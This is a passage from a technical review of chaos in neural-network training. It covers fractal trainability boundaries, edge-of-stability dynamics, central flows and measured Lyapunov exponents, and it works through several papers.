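Kong and Tao prove that in one dimension, under mild conditions, such a loss gives Li-Yorke chaos once the ripples are fine enough. The learning rate only has to be below $1/L$, where $L$ bounds the curvature of the smooth part. They also estimate the Lyapunov exponent, on the assumption that a long run visits its range with stable frequencies:

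$$\lambda \approx \ln\frac{\eta}{\epsilon} + m$$

The constant $m$ depends on the shape of the ripples. For a sine wave it is $-\ln 2$, so the exponent is positive when the learning rate exceeds $2\epsilon$. One of Kong and Tao's experiments used $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, which gives an exponent of 10.8, meaning that a tiny difference grows about 50,000-fold in one step.

The weight in such a run becomes unpredictable after a few steps, but over the long run it spends most of its time near the minima of the smooth part of the loss, with a spread that grows with the learning rate. In Kong and Tao's simulations, different starting points led to the same distribution.

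The Li-Yorke proof does not extend beyond one dimension, and nobody has shown that the losses of real networks have ripples of this kind. Kong and Tao suggest that noise in the training data could create them. They also trained a network with 16 hidden units to predict the sound made by aircraft wing sections, using the full dataset at every step. Training kept wandering at a learning rate of 0.02 but converged to a local minimum at 0.0005.

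### Factoring a number

Sensitivity in runs that do converge matters more for training. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, prove it for a problem that is barely more complicated than the double well: finding two lists of weights, $u$ and $v$, whose inner product equals a target number $y$. The loss is

$$L(u,v) = \tfrac12 (u^\top v - y)^2$$

This is a two-layer network without nonlinearities, trained on one example. Any pair with $u^\top v = y$ has zero loss, so the best solutions form a continuous surface. With one weight in each list and a target of 1, two weights that start equal stay equal and follow the double-well rule exactly.

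For almost every start, gradient descent converges to a minimum below a critical learning rate and fails above it. Liang and Montúfar derive the critical value exactly:

$$\eta^* = \min\left\{\frac{1}{|y|},\; \frac{8}{s + \sqrt{s^2 - 16y\,(u^\top v - y)}}\right\}, \qquad s = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2$$

The limit $1/|y|$ comes from the sharpness at the minima, which equals $\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2$ and is at least $2|y|$. Every minimum is therefore unstable at learning rates above $1/|y|$. The other term is smaller for larger initial weights.

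If $u = 2$, $v = 0$ and the target is 1, then $s = 4$, the square root is $\sqrt{16 + 16} \approx 5.66$, and the second term is $8/9.66 \approx 0.83$. This is below $1/|y| = 1$, so the critical learning rate is 0.83. At 0.80, the run swings back and forth for a few steps and then settles near $u = v = -1$. At 0.85, the loss rises from 0.5 to 69 in four steps and passes 350,000 on the fifth.

At a fixed learning rate below $1/|y|$, the same formula describes a region of starts that converge, apart from exceptions of zero volume. Its boundary is smooth, so it is easy to say whether a given start will converge. Predicting where it will converge is much harder. Liang and Montúfar prove that every neighbourhood of every boundary point, however small, contains:

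- starts that reach a minimum of any chosen size, from the smallest possible upwards
- starts that reach minima with an arbitrarily large imbalance between $u$ and $v$
- starts that end at the saddle point $u = v = 0$, which is not a minimum unless the target is zero.

Some of these outcomes would never occur in practice, because minima with a sharpness above $2/\eta$ are unstable and only a zero-volume set of starting points reaches them. Liang and Montúfar therefore prove a further theorem that ignores such starting points. It shows that, near any boundary point, a positive volume of starting points leads to minima in each range of sharpness between the minimum possible value and $2/\eta$. For example, with a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.4, a random start from a tiny patch around a boundary point can end with a sharpness anywhere from 2 to 5.

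All these minima compute the same function, however, because each has $u^\top v = y$, so the theorem proves only that the final weights and their sharpness are unpredictable. In a larger network, different minima may give different outputs on new data, but this problem has no new data.

### Stretching and folding

A target of zero with one weight in each list shows where the sensitivity comes from. The boundary is then the circle $u^2 + v^2 = 4/\eta$. If $\theta$ is a point's angle around the circle, measured from the diagonal $u = v$, one step of gradient descent keeps the point on the circle and moves it to

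$$\theta_{t+1} = 180^\circ - 3\theta_t$$

The map stretches the circle to three times its length and wraps it around itself three times. Two points a millionth of a degree apart are 14 degrees apart after 15 steps. A run that starts just inside the circle follows this motion for a while before it moves inwards to a minimum. The closer it starts to the circle, the longer it stays there, and the more its final position depends on tiny differences in the starting point.

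For other targets the boundary is not a circle, but Liang and Montúfar show that gradient descent still folds a surrounding region over itself three times. They prove that the number of distinguishable trajectories of $N$ steps grows at least as fast as $3^N$. The exponential rate of this growth, called the topological entropy, is therefore at least $\ln 3$. Gradient descent also has cycles of every length.

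This entropy does not measure how fast two typical runs separate. In the example with target zero, the motion on the circle alone accounts for $\ln 3$, and a random start has zero probability of lying exactly on the circle. The motion along the boundary reduces to a one-dimensional system that meets Devaney's definition of chaos. The full system does not meet it when each list has two or more weights, since Liang and Montúfar prove that it is not topologically transitive in that case.

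### Regularization makes the boundary fractal

Engineers often add a penalty on large weights to the loss, known as $\ell_2$ regularization. In the factoring problem the penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2)$, where $\lambda$ is its strength, not a Lyapunov exponent. Liang and Montúfar prove that this penalty makes the boundary fractal, with fine structure at every scale. It does so even though it removes the minima with very large weights, which might be expected to make training more predictable.

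The case of target zero again shows why. Without the penalty, no start with large weights converges, except for a set of zero volume. With the penalty, a start far from the origin can converge if $u^\top v$ is close enough to zero, because the loss then pushes the weights only weakly while the penalty shrinks them. These starts form a thin spike that sticks out of the region of convergence. The update map is three-to-one near the boundary, so other parts of the boundary map onto the spike and have spikes of their own. Repeating the argument gives infinitely many spikes at smaller and smaller scales.

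Liang and Montúfar project the boundary onto a plane with axes $u^\top v$ and $\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2$, which together determine whether a run converges. They prove that the projected boundary consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself. They also estimate its box-counting dimension, which describes how the number of boxes needed to cover a shape grows as the boxes shrink. Halving the boxes' width doubles the number needed for a smooth curve (dimension 1) and quadruples it for a filled area (dimension 2). For this boundary, the number grows about 2.4-fold, which corresponds to the estimated dimension of 1.249.

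A run that converges ends at either the nearest or the farthest of the best solutions. Both outcomes occur arbitrarily close to infinitely many boundary points. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ and a target of 1, the theorem guarantees convergence for almost every start around $u = 2$, $v = 0$ at learning rates below about 0.80. Below about 0.40, it also guarantees that the run ends at the nearest solution.

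In Liang and Montúfar's plots, the spikes are barely visible when the penalty strength $\lambda$ is close to zero, and they widen as $\lambda$ grows. A weak penalty may therefore make the boundary mathematically fractal while affecting few starting points.

### From factoring to neural networks

The proofs extend from scalars to matrices, but only for initializations that satisfy certain orthogonality conditions, such as multiples of the identity matrix. The problem then splits into independent scalar factorization problems. For general initializations, Liang and Montúfar's simulations show that outcomes are sensitive near the boundary, which looks rough even without regularization. Products of three matrices behave similarly.

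Liang and Montúfar also prove a more general result about folding for networks of any depth with polynomial activation functions and a polynomial loss. For all but finitely many learning rates, gradient descent is a covering map on each piece of weight space that remains after removing a set of zero volume. This means that it covers every part of the piece's image the same number of times, which may be once or more. Chaos by the mechanism above would also require a region that folds over itself and contains a boundary between outcomes. They leave open whether such regions exist in general.

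Their evidence for ReLU networks, which replace negative signals with zero and are not polynomial, is only experimental. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on 50 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using a range of learning rates and the same starting weights each time. At smaller learning rates, the size of the final weights and the final sharpness varied smoothly with the learning rate. At larger ones, both scattered, and the sharpness took almost any value below $2/\eta$, as in the factoring problem. They also varied the starting weights across a two-dimensional slice while using weight decay. The starting weights that led to good solutions, poor solutions and loss blow-up formed fractal-looking patterns. Similar patterns appeared without weight decay.

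### Scans of starting weights and learning rates

Researchers drew such maps long before anyone had a proof. For their 1990 paper *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, Kolen and Pollack trained networks with two inputs, two hidden units and one output on simple logical functions. They varied two of the nine starting weights across a 200 by 200 grid, which took 40,000 training runs per picture. The time to convergence formed intricate patterns. For the logical function "or", they also coloured each starting point by the signs of the final weights. They still found new boundaries between the colours when they zoomed in until neighbouring starting points differed by 0.000016.

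Kolen and Pollack acknowledge that the signs are a crude way to compare networks, because swapping the two hidden units can change the signs without changing the output. The pictures also came from training with learning rates of around 3 and mostly large starting weights. Kolen and Pollack still concluded that researchers should publish their exact starting weights so that others can replicate their results.

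In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) kept the starting weights fixed and varied the learning rates. This is related to perturbing the starting weights, because a tiny change in learning rate moves the weights slightly at the first step and again at every later one. The network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights, and trained on 272 random examples for 500 or 1,000 steps. Each layer had its own learning rate, and each pixel of a 4,096 by 4,096 image showed whether training succeeded or failed for one pair of learning rates.

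Sohl-Dickstein then zoomed in on the boundary about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time. New structure kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude, until neighbouring pixels were too close together to distinguish in 16-digit arithmetic. The result held with tanh and ReLU activations, no nonlinearity, small batches, and a single training example. It also held when he varied the average starting weight instead of one of the learning rates. The estimated fractal dimensions ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, with 1.55 for small batches.

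These numbers describe parts of the boundary that Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand to zoom in on. He notes that other parts must be smooth. For example, if the input layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the output layer trains, so the problem becomes linear regression, whose behaviour has a simple formula.

Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the experiment with a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network had 95,973 weights and was trained with Adam to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, using one learning rate for the attention layers and another for the rest. The boundary's estimated fractal dimension was between 1.54 and 1.98, depending on the region, and the patterns looked statistically similar down to differences of $10^{-11}$ in the learning rates.

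A dimension as high as 1.98 does not show that the boundary is an orderly fractal, because random speckle also has a box-counting dimension close to 2. The boundary also depends on how convergence is defined. Torkamandi counted a run as converged only if its final loss was below 0.4 of its starting value and its loss curve met two other conditions. Runs that end at 0.39 and 0.41 of their starting loss can therefore fall on opposite sides of the boundary, although both have learned about equally well. Sohl-Dickstein used a looser criterion and accepted any run whose average loss over the last 20 steps was below its starting value.

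A fractal boundary does not require a complicated network. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, ran gradient descent on a parabola with a cosine ripple,

$$f(x) = x^2 + \epsilon \cos(2\pi x/\ell)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the height of the ripple and $\ell$ its wavelength. Liu tested learning rates from 0 to 1.5 and found that the boundary between bounded runs and loss blow-up depended on the "roughness" $\epsilon/\ell^2$. It became fractal when the roughness passed about $1/(2\pi^2) \approx 0.05$, which is exactly where the curvature first becomes negative somewhere. In Liu's main example the roughness was 20, about 400 times this threshold, and the boundary had a dimension of 0.996 on a line, where the maximum is 1. The transition also appeared with two ripples of different wavelengths. All of this evidence is numerical and concerns only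 rippled parabolas, so it does not prove that negative curvature makes the boundary fractal in general.

### The cost of a fractal boundary

The share of uncertain outcomes shrinks as $\varepsilon^\alpha$ with the precision $\varepsilon$, and the box-counting dimension determines $\alpha$, the uncertainty exponent. In a $D$-dimensional space, covering a boundary of dimension $D_B$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-D_B}$ boxes of side $\varepsilon$, and each box has volume $\varepsilon^D$. The uncertain region around the boundary therefore has a volume of about $\varepsilon^{D - D_B}$, so $\alpha = D - D_B$. For a boundary in a plane, the dimensions above give:

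| Boundary | Dimension | Uncertainty exponent | Reduction in uncertain share from ten times more precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 1 | 1 | 10-fold |
| Regularized factoring (Liang and Montúfar) | 1.249 | 0.751 | 5.6-fold |
| Small batches (Sohl-Dickstein) | 1.55 | 0.45 | 2.8-fold |
| Roughest transformer region (Torkamandi) | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.05-fold |

At a dimension of 1.55, reducing the share of uncertain settings tenfold requires knowing the learning rates about 170 times more precisely. If 10% of the settings in a region are uncertain when the learning rates are known to within 1%, about 3.5% are still uncertain when the rates are known to within 0.1%.

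The uncertainty exponent gives the rate at which uncertainty shrinks, but the size of the uncertain share depends on which region is scanned. Well inside the region of successful training, there may be no boundary at all. These scans also usually record only success or failure. Two neighbouring settings that both succeed may still produce different models, and the exponent does not measure that difference.

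### How close ordinary training comes

Larger learning rates usually make training faster until it fails, so engineers have a reason to work near the boundary. In an essay about the fractal experiments, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) observes that the best learning rate in a search is typically the largest one at which training still converges. Similarly, Jiménez-González and colleagues found that a small classifier of handwritten digits reached 90% accuracy in the fewest epochs at a learning rate of about 7.5. At roughly that learning rate, nearby copies of the network began to separate exponentially for every starting point they tried.

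The fractal boundary causes the most trouble for methods that tune learning rates automatically by following the slope of the final loss. Near the boundary, that slope changes wildly over tiny distances, and Sohl-Dickstein offers this as an explanation of why these methods are so hard to train. An engineer who tries a few widely spaced learning rates and picks one well below the first failure is much less affected.

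The small starting weights normally used also help keep training predictable. In the factoring problem, when $u$ and $v$ start near zero, the start-dependent term of the critical learning rate is about $2/|y|$, twice the learning rate at which the minima become unstable. Such a start is therefore never close to the chaotic boundary at any learning rate that allows convergence. In the simulations with three matrices, starts near the origin also reached small solutions predictably. Kolen and Pollack found that networks learning "exclusive or" rarely failed when the starting weights were between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. With ranges of 2 to 4, between 5% and 50% failed, depending on the settings.

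The proofs and most of the scans also use a constant learning rate and the full dataset at every step. Large training runs use random batches, and they raise the learning rate gradually and lower it later. Sohl-Dickstein's test with small batches suggests that batches alone do not smooth out the boundary. None of these studies tested a schedule that ends with a small learning rate.

A learning rate can be high enough to make training unstable without being close to the rate at which the loss blows up. In Liang and Montúfar's ReLU networks, the final sharpness was close to $2/\eta$, the stability limit for gradient descent, over a wide range of learning rates $\eta$. Across that range, the final sharpness and the size of the weights varied smoothly with the learning rate, and they became scattered only at larger learning rates.

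## Training at the edge of stability

A learning rate that is safe at the start of training can become too large later, because the curvature of the loss changes as the weights move. Full-batch gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is stable only while the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, stays below $2/\eta$. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the sharpness usually rises to this limit and then hovers there while the loss keeps falling, though unevenly.

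Their basic experiment trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 0.01, the stability limit on sharpness is 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. A quadratic loss would have diverged at this point, but the network's loss soon began to fall again. It rose on some steps but dropped over longer stretches, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

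Cohen and colleagues saw the same pattern in eleven small networks of different designs, a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. They also approximated training with infinitely small steps for one of these classifiers, a deep convolutional network called VGG, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to stay below the limit throughout, but it finished in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16, which takes it to the edge of stability.

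Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness rises. It rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it typically drops near the end of training. The learning rate clearly limits the sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate partway through a run, which raised the limit from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit.

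### Why the loss does not blow up

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, trace the recovery to the cubic term of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. Let $u$ be the sharpest direction and $S$ the sharpness. If the weights are displaced by $x$ along $u$, the gradient becomes approximately

$$\nabla L(\theta + xu) \approx \nabla L(\theta) + xS\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\, \nabla S(\theta)$$

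The middle term changes sign with $x$ and produces the back-and-forth motion. The last term depends on $x^2$, so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so this term always moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and more strongly as the oscillation grows.

Writing $y$ for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, Damian and colleagues reduce the process to two equations:

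$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1 + \eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac{\beta}{2} x_t^2\right)$$

Here $\alpha = -\nabla L \cdot \nabla S$ measures how fast ordinary training raises the sharpness, and $\beta = \|\nabla S\|^2$ measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. At a learning rate of 0.01, one cycle goes as follows:

1. While the oscillation is small, the sharpness rises by $\eta\alpha$ per step.
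2. Above 200, the oscillation grows. At a sharpness of 205, each step multiplies it by $-1.05$, so it doubles in about 14 steps.
3. Once the oscillation is larger than $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, the sharpness starts to fall.
4. Below 200, the oscillation shrinks. At 195, each step multiplies it by $-0.95$. When it is small enough, the sharpness rises again.

Damian and colleagues found that a more detailed version of these equations closely tracked the loss and sharpness of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer. After a few cycles the runs settled into a steady oscillation of size $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$, as the equations predict. Their theorem covers only a limited number of steps, assumes that training would otherwise keep raising the sharpness, and allows only one unstable direction.

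### Is the edge of stability chaotic?

At a sharpness of exactly $2/\eta$, one step multiplies a small difference along the sharpest direction by $1 - \eta \cdot 2/\eta = -1$. The difference changes sign at every step but keeps its size, so the local Lyapunov exponent in that direction is $\ln|-1| = 0$. Because the regime is neutral to first order, a sharpness near $2/\eta$ is not in itself evidence of chaos.

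*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) argues instead that the regime emerges when the system is chaotic, with a positive largest exponent. Measured sharpness is often slightly above the limit of $2/\eta$, which makes the local exponent positive. But an average sharpness above the limit does not guarantee a positive exponent over many steps. On the double-well loss with a learning rate of 1.1, for example, the weight alternates between two points with curvatures of about 0.99 and 2.74. Their average is 1.86, above the limit of 1.82. Yet the two steps multiply the difference between nearby trajectories by $-0.09$ and $-2.01$, so it shrinks to 18% of its size every cycle.

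Damian and colleagues call the dynamics with one unstable direction "far from being chaotic". In their continuous-time approximation of the two equations, a certain combination of $x$ and $y$ stays constant, so each run traces a closed loop. Runs on neighbouring loops may take slightly different times to go round and drift out of step, but they do not keep separating exponentially.

Nearby trajectories can still separate quickly for a while. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, the sharpness rises by 0.05 per step, and the oscillation is a millionth of $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$ when the sharpness reaches 200. By the two equations, the oscillation takes about 240 steps to grow to $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$. A copy whose oscillation starts twice as large takes about 234. By then the difference between the copies has grown 500,000-fold, a finite-time exponent of 0.056 per step. Someone who measured only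 this stretch might mistake the system's periodic motion for chaos.

In most runs, several eigenvalues reach the limit one after another. Damian and colleagues observe that the dynamics then appear "significantly more chaotic". Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give as a reason that $k$ unstable directions involve on the order of $k^2$ interacting quantities, rather than $k$ separate oscillations. They describe the resulting dynamics as often chaotic, and say that even with a single unstable direction the dynamics are highly sensitive to initial conditions. These judgements are based on the equations and the appearance of the curves, not on measured Lyapunov exponents. Liang and Montúfar's proofs do not settle whether these dynamics are chaotic either, because they concern larger learning rates, close to where training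 fails.

### Predicting the average path

Cohen, Damian and colleagues avoid the detailed oscillation by predicting only the path around which the weights oscillate. Over a short stretch, $x$ averages to zero, so the middle term of the gradient cancels out. The average of $x^2$ is not zero, so the push towards lower sharpness remains. This gives a differential equation that they call a central flow:

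$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12 \sigma^2\, \nabla S(w)\right]$$

They set the variance of the oscillation, $\sigma^2$, to $2\alpha/\beta$, the only value that holds the sharpness at $2/\eta$. This is the square of the steady oscillation in the two equations above. With several unstable directions, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces $\sigma^2$. Below the edge of stability, the extra term is zero, which leaves gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

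Tests of central flows covered three optimizers: gradient descent, RMSProp (Adam without momentum), and a simplified RMSProp with one step size for all weights. They used six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and the sequence model Mamba, on a subset of CIFAR-10 and a synthetic sorting task. Each run and its central flow started from the same weights and generally stayed close, much closer than the run stayed to a flow that ignores the oscillations. The central flow also matched the smoothed loss curve and, in general, the network's outputs. In an image transformer with three unstable directions, it predicted the variance of the oscillation along each direction, even though the oscillations looked erratic.

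The central flow matched real training somewhat less closely for RMSProp than for gradient descent. The match also worsened at larger learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with ReLU activations, and it was often poorer with cross-entropy than with mean squared error. At very large learning rates, some real runs blew up partway through, but the central flow never did. Cohen and colleagues don't settle whether a corrected flow could follow such runs or whether the runs are too chaotic for any flow to follow. The method does not yet cover momentum or random batches, and the computation it requires has limited the tests to small networks.

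The original derivation is also heuristic. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a firmer one, deriving the central flow as the formal limit of gradient descent when a certain parameter goes to zero. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds a separate equation for the size of the oscillation, so the oscillation lags behind the sharpness. This reproduces the overshoot when the sharpness first reaches $2/\eta$, whereas in the central flow the sharpness stops at that value. On a convolutional network, however, the two flows stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent, so the extra equation did not remove most of the remaining error in the weights.

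### Random batches and Adam

Under SGD, the full-batch sharpness tends to stay below $2/\eta$, and further below it for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that "batch sharpness" settles at $2/\eta$ instead. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the lower full-batch sharpness by adding batch noise to the self-stabilization equations:

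$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1 + \eta y_t)\,x_t - \eta \zeta_t$$

The noise $\zeta_t$ keeps adding to the oscillation. For the average of $x^2$ to stay constant, the factor $1 + \eta y_t$ must shrink the oscillation by enough to compensate, so $y$ must be negative on average. The sharpness then settles below $2/\eta$ by

$$\Delta S \approx \frac{\eta\beta\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha}$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the batch gradient along the sharpest direction. Averaging over $b$ examples divides this variance by $b$, so doubling the batch size should halve the gap.

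At a learning rate of 0.01, where $2/\eta$ is 200, Liao and colleagues measured these values on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with mean squared error:

| Network | Sharpness, full batch | Sharpness, batches of 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | 207.8 | 190.8 | 17 |
| Convolutional | 202 | 131 | 71 |

In the fully connected network, the gap shrank as $b^{-1.27}$, slightly faster than the predicted $b^{-1}$. This supports the mechanism but does not test the predicted size of the gap. The formula uses the value of $\alpha$ on the smooth reference path, but Liao and colleagues measured it at the oscillating weights, where it was often negative. The result also depends on the loss. When they trained the convolutional network with cross-entropy, its sharpness peaked at around 95 and fell to about 15, so it never reached the edge of stability.

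In their equation, if two copies receive the same batches, with the same noise and equal sharpness, the noise cancels when one copy is subtracted from the other. The factor $1 + \eta y_t$ then, on average, shrinks the difference between them along the sharpest direction. Real batches complicate this because each has its own curvature as well as its own gradient. Batch sharpness does not give the exponent, because it averages curvature along the batch gradients rather than along the difference between the copies.

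Full-batch Adam has its own edge of stability, with the preconditioned sharpness near $38/\eta$. In their study of adaptive optimizers, Cohen and colleagues found that seven related methods settle near the same value. The ordinary sharpness may keep rising meanwhile, as *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* points out, so a plot of it can fail to show that Adam is at the edge. In the central-flow paper, Cohen and colleagues caution that adaptive optimizers could behave quite differently with random batches.

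### Two runs on the same average path

An accurate central flow limits how far apart the oscillations alone can drive two runs. If each run stays within a distance $r$ of its own central flow, and the two flows are $d$ apart, the runs are at most $d + 2r$ apart, so the oscillations add at most $2r$ even if they are chaotic. Regular oscillations can also keep two runs apart. With one unstable direction, two copies can settle on opposite sides of the valley at every step and stay $2\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$ apart indefinitely while following the same average path.

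The flows themselves can also separate, as they do when they start on opposite sides of the crest in the double-well loss. Comparing a run with a central flow that starts from the same weights cannot reveal this sensitivity, because the comparison uses only one starting point.

The close match between the central flow and the training run is still indirect evidence against strong amplification. A central flow only approximates the run, so small errors separate the two throughout training. If the average dynamics magnified every difference exponentially, the two would soon diverge. Theoretical bounds on the distance between gradient descent and gradient flow grow exponentially, at a rate set by the most negative curvature, but Cohen and colleagues report that these bounds greatly overstate the distance in practice. The evidence comes from small networks trained on the full dataset, and the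 distance between the run and the flow grew faster at larger learning rates.

Two runs on the same average path can still produce models that give different answers if they stop at different points in their oscillation. Cohen and colleagues show that a network's output on one example swings erratically during training, while the output along the central flow changes smoothly. Averaging the weights over recent steps, or lowering the learning rate before stopping, brings a run closer to its average path. This reduces disagreements caused by the oscillation, but two runs whose average paths have separated will still produce different models.

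## Lyapunov exponents measured in small networks

A central flow gives only indirect evidence about how fast nearby runs separate. A few researchers have measured the separation directly, using networks small enough that they could train them hundreds of times or compute the full Hessian at every step. Their results seem to conflict. Herrmann and colleagues found locally chaotic directions throughout training at ordinary learning rates, whereas later experiments found exponential separation only at much larger ones. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the researchers measured separation.

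### Two ways to measure an exponent

One method applies the tangent equation along a recorded run. Let $J_t = I - \eta H_t$, the matrix in that equation, be the Jacobian of step $t$. The product $Y_t = J_{t-1} \cdots J_1 J_0$ covers the first $t$ steps, and the finite-time Lyapunov exponents are the eigenvalues of

$$\Lambda_t = \frac{1}{2t} \ln\left(Y_t^\top Y_t\right)$$

A network with $N$ weights has $N$ exponents, each with its own starting direction. The largest gives the growth rate of the tiny initial difference that grows fastest over those $t$ steps. The calculation is linear, so the growth never saturates, but it takes a lot of computation. A network with 5,000 weights has a Hessian with 25 million entries, and Herrmann and colleagues computed a full Hessian at every step. When only the largest few exponents are needed, it takes less computation to follow a few difference vectors,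 making them perpendicular again after each step so that they don't all line up with the fastest-growing direction.

The alternative is to train slightly perturbed copies. Danovski and colleagues add a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to every weight, train each copy separately, and sum the absolute differences between its weights and those of the original. If $d_j(t)$ is this distance for copy $j$ and there are $M$ copies, the exponent is

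$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{\tau} \ln \frac{\frac1M\sum_j d_j(\tau)}{\frac1M\sum_j d_j(0)}$$

where $\tau$ is the time at which the growth levels off. They repeat this around many starting points and average the results. The method works with ordinary training code and needs no Hessian, but the answer depends on the choice of $\tau$.

The two methods can give different numbers for the same run. The largest Jacobian exponent measures growth along the most sensitive direction, while a random perturbation of $N$ weights has only about $1/\sqrt N$ of its length along any one direction. Suppose a network has 50,000 weights and a single direction in which differences grow at 0.68 per epoch, while all other differences keep their size. The growing part starts at about 1/224 of the total, so it takes $\ln(224)/0.68 \approx 8$ epochs to become as large as the rest. Someone who used a random perturbation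 and measured only those eight epochs would find almost no growth.

Averaging the distances before taking the logarithm has the opposite effect, because the copy that diverges fastest then dominates the average. If four copies separate tenfold in 30 epochs and a fifth separates 10,000-fold, the formula gives 0.25 per epoch, while the average of the five separate exponents is 0.12.

### Early growth at ordinary learning rates

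Herrmann and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and a small convolutional network, on 16 by 16 pixel images of handwritten digits (USPS) and clothing (FashionMNIST). They used SGD and computed Jacobian products. For most of training, practically no curvature exceeded $2/\eta$, so nearly all the locally chaotic directions had negative curvature.

The finite-time exponents were positive at the start and then fell towards zero. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the dynamics are chaotic at first and approach a regime where distances grow more slowly than any exponential. But an exponent measured from the start of the run averages growth over the whole run, so it falls towards zero once growth stops. The decline therefore doesn't show how late training changes the distance between trajectories.

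To find that out, one has to subtract the early growth. Suppose the exponent of a particular difference is 0.01 per step over the first 1,000 steps, which is a total logarithmic growth of 10. The exponent over the first 2,000 steps could then take several values:

| Exponent over 2,000 steps | Total logarithmic growth | Exponent over the second 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 12 | 0.002 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 0 |
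| 0.004 | 8 | −0.002 |

In all three cases the exponent falls but stays positive. Herrmann and colleagues found no negative exponents and infer that similar networks should keep separating after reaching their best performance. This doesn't follow, because the difference in the last row is already shrinking.

They also tested the prediction by training perturbed copies. They trained a network until its accuracy converged, computed the exponents and their directions, and then restarted from the same seed with an initial perturbation of length 0.1. The perturbation pointed along the most sensitive direction, the least sensitive direction, a random mixture of sensitive directions, a random mixture of insensitive directions, or a completely random direction. In all five cases, the distance from the original network kept growing after the accuracy had levelled off. It reached about 1 in the main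 runs without momentum, and up to 12 in further experiments that covered other architectures and momentum. For comparison, two networks with independent standard starting weights would be about 6.4 apart.

The copies did not always separate in the predicted order, which suggests that even a change of 0.1 is large enough for nonlinear effects to matter. The bounds calculated from the largest and smallest exponents did hold. The separated networks performed about equally well, and accuracy dropped clearly only when the initial change was 10 or more.

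Herrmann and colleagues fitted the distance with a formula that combines steady drift and a random walk:

$$d(t) \approx \sqrt{\alpha t^2 + \beta t}$$

The $\beta t$ term describes random pushes that partly cancel, which alone would make the distance grow as $\sqrt t$. The $\alpha t^2$ term describes a constant difference between the two networks' average gradients, which alone would make the distance grow in proportion to $t$. The $\alpha t^2$ term becomes the larger one after about $\beta/\alpha$ steps. Neither term involves exponential amplification.

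The fit is good over the plotted range, but it has two adjustable parameters and describes a curve that rises smoothly by a factor of about ten. The source of the random walk is also unclear. The formula assumes that each network receives independent noise, yet the copies started from the same seed. If that seed also fixed the order of the batches, both networks would share most of the batch noise, which would cancel in the difference between them. Herrmann and colleagues could not train long enough to see whether the distance eventually stops growing.

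### Negative curvature and learning

In the same study, Herrmann and colleagues tested whether networks can learn without locally chaotic directions. At every step, they computed all the eigenvectors of the Hessian and removed the part of the update along chosen ones. Removing the locally chaotic directions left the network stuck at a much lower accuracy, and so did removing the directions of negative curvature, which were nearly the same set. Removing every direction of positive curvature harmed learning only slightly. They saw this pattern on both datasets and in both kinds of network. In other runs, they started the removal after 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps, and each time learning slowed from that point on.

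The result is surprising because the gradient lies mostly along directions of positive curvature. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the loss still has far to fall along directions of negative curvature, whereas the network is already close to a minimum along directions of positive curvature. In their networks, the number of negative eigenvalues fell during training and the number of positive ones rose, as this explanation predicts.

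They conclude that locally chaotic dynamics are inevitable if SGD is to train well. The experiment supports the narrower claim that networks need to move along directions of negative curvature. Near a crest with curvature $-1$, at a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies both a weight's distance from the crest and the gap between two copies by 1.1. Deleting the update in this direction stops the copies from separating, but it also leaves the weight stuck near the crest. The experiment removes movement and sensitivity together, so it cannot show that sensitivity itself helps.

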